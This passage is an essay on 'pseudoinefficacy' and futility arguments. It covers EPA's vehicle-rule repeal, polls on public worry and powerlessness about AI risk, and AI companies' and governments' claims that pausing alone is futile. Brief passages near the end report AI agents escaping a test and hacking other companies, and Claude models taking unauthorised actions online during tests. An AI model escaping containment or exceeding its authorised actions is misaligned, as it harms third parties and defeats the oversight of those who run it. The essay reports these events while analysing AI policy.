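### Strategy or feeling

A lawyer who tells a court that an agency's rules are futile may not feel discouraged. Lawyers often make several arguments in case one fails, and the small-share defence is useful to a government that opposes regulation for other reasons, such as its cost.

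EPA's behaviour fits this explanation better than pseudoinefficacy. Its position has changed from one administration to the next, although American vehicles have remained a small part of a global problem. When it proposed the repeal in 2025, EPA also argued that climate science was too uncertain, but it dropped that argument from the final rule. According to Harvard Law School, the challengers complain that EPA did the technical analysis behind the final rule after public comment had closed. EPA replies that its analysis confirmed similar modelling that members of the public had submitted. But if the complaint is right, EPA reached its conclusion before it had much of the evidence.

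In 2007 the Supreme Court saw something similar in EPA, which was telling the justices that cutting vehicle emissions would achieve nothing noticeable while enthusiastically supporting voluntary programmes to cut emissions. The Court quoted a lower-court judge, David Tatel, who remarked that EPA would presumably not bother with these programmes if it thought they had no effect.

A government that sincerely believed it could do too little alone should want others to act too, just as a person who thinks one household is too small to matter might welcome a law that covers everyone. The Trump administration instead ordered the US to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement in January 2025, about six months before EPA proposed repealing the vehicle standards as futile.

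Some officials may sincerely believe that the rules are pointless. Even so, the remedies that Västfjäll and Slovic tested on donors would probably do little to change the policy. A reminder about the drowning child might move a discouraged official, but EPA could accept that its standards do some good and still defend the repeal by arguing that Congress never authorised them.

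## AI risk: worry, powerlessness and action among the public

Some AI researchers and company leaders fear that future AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone. Pseudoinefficacy in the strict sense hardly applies to this danger, because it requires some people who can be helped and others who can't. An effort to prevent extinction would either save everyone from it or save no one.

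Drop-in-the-bucket thinking fits AI risk much better. Someone who writes to a politician about AI is one person among more than eight billion, and may conclude that the letter is pointless. This could also be actual inefficacy, if the politician ignores the letter or has no influence over AI companies.

Extinction also differs from the refugee camps because the rest of the problem can affect how much good an action does. Suppose one kind of AI disaster and a separate danger each have a 10% chance of killing everyone. Preventing the AI disaster raises humanity's chance of survival from 81% to 90%. If the other danger had a 90% chance instead, preventing the AI disaster would raise the chance of survival only from 9% to 10%. So a person who thinks something else will almost certainly kill everyone has a good reason to see less value in preventing this disaster. The official with the water had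 no such reason, since the people saved in the large camp were just as safe as those saved in the small one.

### Harms that nobody can now prevent

A strict case of pseudoinefficacy would need an AI harm that some people have already suffered but others could still avoid. In August 2025 newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blamed a chatbot. A charity that protects children from such chatbots can't help him, but it might help others. Donors would be showing pseudoinefficacy if thinking about him made them less willing to fund that protection.

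The little evidence available suggests the opposite. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that hardly anyone searched the internet for "AI regulation" until stories about such suicides became prominent. But searching isn't giving money, and people also learned from the stories that the danger to other children was real. A fair test would give every donor the same evidence about that danger, then remind only half of them of the children who had died.

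### How worried people are

Worry about AI is widespread. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a survey centre. In it, 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Those who said too fast included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten respondents wanted the government to make it a high priority to keep AI under human control.

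Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies. Other polls found milder views. In a poll described in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), only half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast. In a survey of 1,330 Americans for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years and 17% a positive one. Nearly two thirds said the government had done too little to regulate it.

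People can worry about many issues at once, so asking how AI compares with their other worries is more revealing than asking about AI alone. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries in June 2025. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

A year later, GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security. AI may have become a higher priority, but the polls covered different countries and asked different questions. Asking about the next five years also makes people more likely to name a technology they expect to become more powerful.

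### Control over AI and influence over policy

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told a reporter that he worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks and mentioned the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). He is probably right, since one truck driver can't control the development of AI, but he would be mistaken to conclude that he could have no influence at all.

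It is hard to know how many people share his feeling, because most questions about control concern AI in a person's own life. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don't think they have a say whether AI is used* reports that many people want more say over AI in their medical care than they have. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) begins with Formula 1 drivers who complain that AI now helps decide when their engines deliver power. How much control people have over AI in their own lives may not match how much influence they think the public has over AI policy. For example, a patient might have no say in whether a doctor uses AI and still believe that voters could force the government to regulate it.

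*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) calls it essential to understand whether people feel they influence AI's development, but its text gives no figure for this. Polls on trust come closer to measuring this. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes similar doubts across age groups and education levels. But someone who expects the government to fail if left alone may still think that public pressure could change its policy.

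### Hope, fear and the belief that regulation works

In 2023 Johanna Roniger, then a master's student at Oxford, ran an experiment with 1,200 Americans that measured one belief about efficacy. Some participants read no article about AI. The others read one of three articles explaining that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. One article described only the dangers, one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

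The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers thought the risk of extinction was extremely high, compared with 2% of people who had read nothing. It also increased support for a six-month pause on some AI development the most. People who felt more fear were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt more hope were less likely to.

The results for regulation were different. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article. Roniger's analysis suggests this was partly because they thought regulation would be more effective. These readers also found their article more credible.

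This is weak evidence that people support a policy more when they expect it to work. The three articles did not differ significantly in their effect on support for regulation, so the hopeful article's advantage may be due to chance. Roniger also measured the belief that regulation works but did not vary it separately, so people who already favoured regulation may have been more willing to call it effective. Roniger advises caution too, because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses.

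The belief was also about what a government agency could achieve. Someone can be sure that an agency would make AI safer but also that their own letter would do nothing to create one. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about people who feel their own actions are too small to matter.

Readers of the hopeful and frightening articles were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information about AI risk or talk to someone about it. Strong hope and strong fear were both associated with these intentions. The extended parallel process model predicts that frightened people will turn away if they see no useful response. Roniger found little sign of this, but did not track what participants did afterward.

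### Why messages about extinction did badly

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out which warnings about AI would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw each message about three times on average.

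Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about extinction did worst, coming last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes.

This method shows only how messages compare with one another. A message could come last out of 18 and still persuade many people who would otherwise have done nothing. Participants also didn't have to sign or send anything, so the most compelling messages may not be the ones that lead to action.

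Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction fared poorly because people avoid reminders of their own death and reject messages that bring it to mind. They add that people underestimate how fast exponential growth can be and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They do not attribute the result to a sense of futility.

The experiment tested none of these explanations, and its results cast doubt on the one about death, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind yet did better. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves, and the researchers think such deaths help explain why messages about children are so powerful. Unfamiliarity is a better explanation, since people know what a nuclear explosion looks like and can easily imagine losing a child.

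Futility doesn't explain the ranking well either. An ordinary person has little more influence over nuclear weapons than over advanced AI, though treaties and protests may make nuclear weapons seem easier to control. To learn whether futility matters, the researchers would have needed to ask people how much good they thought signing a petition would do.

### Willing to sign, but not signing

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about automation and AI in late 2024. The survey was about jobs and the economy and did not mention extinction. Some people read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement from a fictitious politician, and a control group read none. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three real petitions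 on Change.org.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Balanced | 4 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | no significant change |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want government action but no more likely to say they would sign. This looks like worry without action, although willingness to sign didn't fall on average. The optimistic and balanced statements both reduced willingness to sign, and the balanced one also increased demand for intervention. These falls occurred mainly among people with no clear prior opinion about AI and jobs.

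The gap between saying one would sign a petition and signing it was far larger than any of these effects. Across all the groups, about 43% of people said they would sign and about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would.

Some of that gap comes from the procedure. The polling company did not let the researchers put the Change.org link beside the question about signing, so people saw it only on the last screen of a long survey. Many may have wanted to finish and collect their payment. Signing also meant giving their names on a public website.

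Others may have doubted that the petitions would achieve anything, and they could well have been right. The researchers had written the petitions for the experiment and started each with about 30 fake signatures, so that early signers would not worry about being identified. So few names are unlikely to influence a government. Battiston and colleagues did not ask people how effective they thought signing would be, so we can't tell how many did not sign for this reason.

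A few months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again. The statements no longer had a detectable effect on the policies people wanted. But about half of the participants said they had become or would become politically active on AI and automation, mostly by discussing it with family, friends and colleagues. If conversation counts as action, action is more common than the 3% suggests.

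### A missing experiment

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have changed how much influence people feel they have over AI risk and then measured what they did. Researchers have more often tried to change how large people think the risk is. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who came to a talk at Harvard by Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or something similarly bad rose from about 50% to about 70%. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether people felt they could do anything about the risk.

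The nearest experiment concerns other political causes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, farm animals and facial recognition. In the second of two studies, with 9,950 people, the chatbots used eight strategies, one of which was to give evidence that specific individual actions lead to measurable results. A control group discussed a neutral subject such as recycling.

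On average, the persuasive conversations increased signing by 19.7 percentage points. Giving information about the issue was the least effective strategy, increasing signing by 16.2 points. Giving evidence that individual actions work was no more effective than helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2 points) or leading them through a series of small commitments (20.6 points). With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone could produce differences of around four points, so evidence about individual impact may have been no more effective than information about the issue.

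This counts against the idea that a sense of futility is the main thing that stops people from signing petitions. Many people signed after a chatbot talked to them for a few minutes and then gave them an easy way to do it. The increase was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which is encouraging for campaigners on AI, since most of the public already shares their concern. But signing a petition against rising child poverty may feel more useful than signing one against human extinction, and the participants were paid to take part in the conversation.

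An experiment on AI risk could start with people who are already worried and give half of them accurate evidence that politicians respond to letters. Researchers would then measure how much good participants thought a letter would do and whether they sent one. To test for drop-in-the-bucket thinking, the researchers could give everyone the same evidence and vary the comparison. Some people would read that their letter was one of a few dozen their representative would receive about AI that month, and others that they were one of eight billion people at risk. If the second group wrote fewer letters, the size of the problem would have discouraged them even though a letter could do just as much.

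### Other reasons for doing nothing

Many people who worry about AI may have more urgent problems. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 48.6% of Americans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% thought so for themselves. Extinction would kill the respondents too, so many of those who saw more risk to society than to themselves were probably thinking of something less drastic. People who are struggling to pay the rent and expect AI to harm mainly others have an obvious reason to deal with the rent first.

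We could test this explanation by comparing people who rank AI as their top concern with people who put immigration or the climate first. If low priority is the whole explanation, the two groups should be about equally active. If the people most concerned about AI do less, something else must be holding them back.

Uncertainty may also keep people from acting. In the Annenberg survey, about a third of Americans expected AI to do equal amounts of good and harm. In the group that Battiston and colleagues showed no statement, only 24% knew that language models work by prediction. People who aren't sure what AI will do, or which policy would help, may reasonably wait before supporting one. This could explain why the balanced statement, which stressed that the future was uncertain, made people less willing to sign.

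Distrust of politicians is easy to confuse with drop-in-the-bucket thinking, because both can make writing to a politician seem useless. People who distrust politicians expect them to ignore ten thousand letters as readily as one, while people who feel like a drop in the bucket may believe that ten thousand letters would work but doubt that their own would matter. Pollsters could distinguish the two by asking about the effect of a single letter and of a large campaign. Telling people who distrust politicians that small contributions add up would not help, but showing them evidence that politicians had changed their minds might.

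People may also do nothing because they can't think of anything to do. Someone who worries about the climate can turn down the heating, but households have no equally familiar way to make AI safer. In the focus groups held by Trippenbach and colleagues, people who feared for their jobs seldom thought of political action and often felt that it was up to them to retrain. Opposition to data centres may be growing partly because people can fight local planning decisions, though many opponents care more about electricity bills than extinction. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area and 21% were in favour, and the issue became important in several races before the 2026 midterm elections.

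### An argument from what millions could do

In late November, Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, offered seven suggestions to people who can't work on the problem full time. Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The list starts with talking candidly to friends, family and colleagues, speaking up on social media, and writing to, calling or visiting elected representatives.

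Wiblin accepts that each person has only "a modest effect", but thinks the public as a whole could have more influence than the AI companies. Large majorities already want AI to develop more carefully, but Wiblin thinks they lack influence because they don't yet consider the issue extremely important. Politicians fear public opinion, especially blame for a disaster they had been warned about. If AI risk became a top priority, the American government could stop a race to build superintelligent AI fairly easily. Only a few thousand experts know how to build it, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in huge buildings at known locations.

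This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the public is powerless. But it doesn't show that one more person should join in, because a group can achieve a great deal even if its last member adds nothing. As with gifts towards a well, the case for joining depends on how likely one more voice is to change the outcome. Worried voters also have to change government policy, and the policy has to work even though other countries are developing AI too.

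Wiblin partly fills this gap by arguing that opinions spread. Suppose each person who speaks up persuades, on average, half a person to do the same. One person then leads to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, or two people in total. If the average were nine tenths of a person, the total would be ten. Nobody knows the real figure, and it probably falls as a campaign runs out of people who are easy to persuade. But one conversation can shift public opinion by more than one person's share.

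Comparing oneself with eight billion people can also mislead, because politicians hear from very few of them. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) describes leading the campaign group ControlAI's work in Canada for a year. Canada has about 430 members of parliament and senators, and Ishual reports personally briefing more than 135 of them for at least half an hour each. More than 40 now publicly support the group's statement on AI.

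Ishual did this as a job, with an organisation's help, so the example is weak evidence of what a truck driver could achieve in an evening. People whose campaigns go badly are also less likely to write about them, and a politician who supports a statement may never vote for a law. Still, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, lists existing groups that volunteers could join and argues that such groups have far too little money. Gates founded one of these groups, and the groups wrote most of the descriptions. If Gates is right about how few people are involved, a new volunteer would be joining a small campaign and could matter much more to it than one person in eight billion would seem to.

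## AI risk: companies and governments that say restraint alone is futile

Even some of the people who run AI companies say they can't slow the development of AI by themselves. They argue that if one company or country holds back, its rivals will carry on, so it would give up a great deal without protecting anyone.

The strongest version of the argument is that holding back alone makes everyone less safe. A company that stops training new models loses customers, investors and staff, many of them to competitors. Those competitors may take fewer precautions, and the careful company can no longer study the most advanced models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both are worse off if both betray than if neither does.

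### How much of the work rivals would replace

As with emissions in the climate cases, only the extra work that rivals do because one company has stopped counts as substitution.

Suppose three companies each plan a project with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 6%. One cancels its project, and the other two take on some of the work.

| Share of the cancelled work that rivals replace | Total risk if their extra work is equally careful | Total risk if their extra work is twice as dangerous |
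|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% |
| Half | 5% | 6% |
| All | 6% | 8% |

If rivals replace none of the company's work, the risk falls by a third even though both of them carry on as before. Calling that futile because most of the danger remains would be drop-in-the-bucket thinking. If equally careful rivals replace all of the work, giving up the project doesn't reduce the risk, which is actual inefficacy. If more reckless rivals replace all of it, the company's restraint does harm. In general, restraint helps as long as the share replaced, multiplied by the danger of the rivals' work relative to the company's, is less than one, but nobody has measured either number.

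Rivals can cancel out most of a long pause by the leading AI company, but a short pause is harder to cancel out. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and every company moves at the same speed. If the leader pauses for six weeks, the next level of AI arrives six weeks later, because no rival gets there first. If it pauses for a year, the next level arrives only three months later, because a rival overtakes it. A company that is three months behind could stop for good without delaying that level at all.

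Rivals may also slow down when they have nobody to follow. *America First*, an essay in the newsletter mtslive, proposes measuring how much of each foreign company's progress depends on American models. If Chinese companies were six months behind and would move at half speed without new American models to learn from, they would need a year to reach the point where the Americans had stopped. The essay calls its argument speculative, but with this measurement people could put a number on substitution instead of guessing.

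### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pausing if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the company argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It accepts that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The company will now take some precautions regardless of what other developers do, such as its existing protections against people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends stronger precautions to the whole industry, but "cannot commit to following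 them unilaterally". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *TIME* such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also cited a RAND report which found that stopping the world's most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". This is a doubt about self-efficacy (whether the company could do what it had promised), while the argument about rivals is a doubt about response efficacy (whether doing it would make anyone safer).

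The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI explain that a footnote had let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because that could mean an expensive pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

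Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a significant lead, or if all its closest competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. The first condition makes sense because a leader's delay achieves most while nobody can overtake it. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is in the lead, and it requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model. When the leaders are only a few months apart, that requirement may never be met.

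### What one company's restraint can change

The case for acting alone is that a company can influence its rivals as well as its own models. Anthropic reports that within months of its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so and say that these policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

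Governments also played a part by persuading 16 companies to promise such policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A company gives up much less by publishing a policy than by stopping work, so rivals who copied the policy might not copy a pause. But if Anthropic's example helped change the law, its restraint had an effect that a calculation about its own models alone would leave out.

Companies can also follow one another in weakening their commitments. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to do so. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

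Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible warning that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have moved others to act. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway would be a weaker warning. Anthropic replies that tests of dangerous abilities often give ambiguous results. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but it can't show that the risk is high either. A pause based on such evidence might not persuade anyone.

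*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, accepts that one developer could pause immediately but says that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause. A lone pause would change who was in front without starting the wider discussion that the company thinks is missing. It could still accomplish something, and Anthropic's behaviour since then suggests that the company sees some value in acting alone.

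OpenAI paused some training that summer after its AI agents escaped from a test and hacked into at least two other companies. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both pauses followed embarrassing security failures, so they don't show that a company would stop for the public's sake alone. Neither company was stopping altogether, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

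Anthropic later delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The precautions should make that model safer whatever other companies do. Anthropic completed its stock market debut in November, so the delay evidently didn't ruin the company, though a year's delay might have.

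### The race with China

Governments make the same argument about other countries. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that the president has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told them she saw no reason the country couldn't be more humane about it than to say, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it."

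Stewart's objection works well against an appeal to other people's bad behaviour, but the administration worries about what happens to America if it falls behind. Even if the same AI would exist either way, it may matter a great deal who has it. Anthropic shares this worry and argues that democracies must lead because the Chinese Communist Party could use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule. On this view, a pause that China ignored would do more harm than good.

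How much the argument that restraint alone is futile can justify depends on the size of the American lead. Anthropic says that democracies have far more computing power but that Chinese companies are "not far behind" in the quality of their models. A country with a large lead can use some of it to work on safety, but waiting is riskier when the lead is small. Whatever its size, the lead is not a reason to reject precautions that cause no delay, such as requiring companies to report accidents.

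People who make this argument also treat China's behaviour as fixed. Wiblin lists ways the United States might change it. American officials could share the evidence that had alarmed them, offer concessions such as looser limits on chip exports, make threats or, as a last resort, sabotage Chinese projects. Some of these measures could fail badly, and sabotage could start a wider conflict. But an official who says that restraint is futile because China will race ahead should at least have considered whether China could be persuaded not to.

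The White House has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote to his November essay. Officials would have little reason to agree to this if they thought nothing they did affected China, so their main objection may be to slowing down.

### Slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which is reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers accept that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work, but they don't conclude that nothing can be done. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone at once, though they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

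By one early count, the signers included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many were senior, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk about extinction, thought the letter was far too mild. He welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, but doubted that better security and oversight would restrain an AI that could improve itself. If he is right, extra time is useful mainly for deciding not to build such an AI.

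A joint slowdown may be easier to achieve than it would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company would want to keep going even if it knew that its rivals had stopped. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If its rivals feel the same way, they mostly need proof that the others have slowed down. If some would rather carry on in secret and take the lead, a joint slowdown would also require penalties for doing so. Proof is hard to get, because a company can hide a training run much more easily than a country can hide a missile silo.

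Amodei proposes acting both alone and with others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic would begin by giving outside inspectors the same kind of access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits, with government help because some agreements between competitors may be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would seek a deal with authoritarian ones.

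In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded inspectors, and limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. Anthropic also adopted a trial rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. Only the first depends on rivals, so substitution is just part of his case. Someone who accepted the other two might oppose a long pause even if every country agreed to it.

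He also describes how one company can influence others. When people turn down another company's job offer to join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell that company why. He says rivals almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This is his own account, but it describes a benefit of restraint that the argument about rivals leaves out.

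Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes similar timing in June, when Anthropic raised the idea of a pause days after reportedly filing to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. A leading company may gain from rules that preserve its lead. But those rules might also reduce the danger, and the company's interest doesn't settle whether they would.

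Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January and may pass a bill, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may resist it. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged companies to start pacing development together rather than wait for a law.

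### Countries that do not lead in AI

Most governments have no leading AI company to restrain, so they have even more reason to think their choices don't matter. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham wants to use that position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and accidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

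The plan addresses the substitution argument by trying to bind the United States and China as well, since both belong to the G20. But a statement of principles may not bind anybody, and members can agree to human control without agreeing on what it forbids. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee requested in September. Waiting makes sense if companies would move their work abroad to avoid a British law, but less sense for rules that would be useful even if no other country copied them.

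Wiblin goes further and argues that a middle power, a country with some influence but no dominant AI industry, could start a worldwide shift by declaring AI companies' attempts to build self-improving AI a national emergency. Other governments would then find it easier to treat the danger as a priority. The substitution objection doesn't apply here, because the country would not be giving up any work that a rival could take over. But if no other government followed, the declaration would achieve very little.

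Wiblin gives no example of such a shift in AI policy, so no one knows how large the chance is. There is better evidence that a middle power can do something smaller, such as run its own tests of AI models, which Britain did without needing an agreement with anyone. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. An incident of that kind was one of the two that preceded Anthropic's pause in training.

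### Sound judgement, excuse or oversight

People who say that restraint alone is futile may be right that their rivals would continue, may want an excuse to keep going, or may have overlooked what restraint would achieve. All three can be true of the same person, and the statement alone seldom shows which are.

The pauses of 2026 could help test the claim that rivals replace everything a careful company gives up. Researchers could check whether competitors hired more people, won more customers or brought forward their plans while Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back. A few pauses would not settle the question, because companies change their schedules for many reasons, but the claim would be hard to defend if competitors hardly reacted.

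If the claim that restraint is futile is an excuse, it is likely to follow the speaker's interests more closely than the facts. One test, also used for the small-share defence, is whether the speaker wants rules that cover everyone. Anthropic does fairly well on this test, since it asks for laws that would bind both itself and its rivals. In March, however, Williams and Freund thought that it was doing less to promote regulation than its own reasoning required. Support for general rules is also weak evidence of good faith when it comes from a leading company that might benefit from them. Anthropic would be more convincing if it slowed down while clearly ahead, or backed a rule that would probably end its lead.

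We could test whether people have overlooked partial gains by asking them to write down what a six-week delay would change. A full answer would cover the safety of the company's own model, the date at which the most advanced AI arrives and the behaviour of other companies. Someone who answered "nothing", solely because rivals would carry on, would have skipped most of the question. Anthropic's documents discuss such gains, so the company has not overlooked them, though it may give them too little weight.

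No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured whether AI company staff or government officials feel that restraint is futile. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" showed that they were worried, but they also asked for a government effort, which suggests that they had not given up. Anthropic quotes an employee who sometimes feels that "nothing I do matters", but the employee was talking about how well Claude now does the work.

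An experiment could ask people at AI companies who say restraint alone is futile to rate how worthwhile a safety precaution would be for their company's next model. Everyone would read the same evidence that the precaution cuts the chance of a serious accident with that model, and that rivals will behave the same way whether or not the company adopts it. Half would also read about the dangerous models those rivals are building. If that half thought the precaution would prevent less harm from their own model, they would be making the same mistake as the students who thought clean water did less good in a larger camp.
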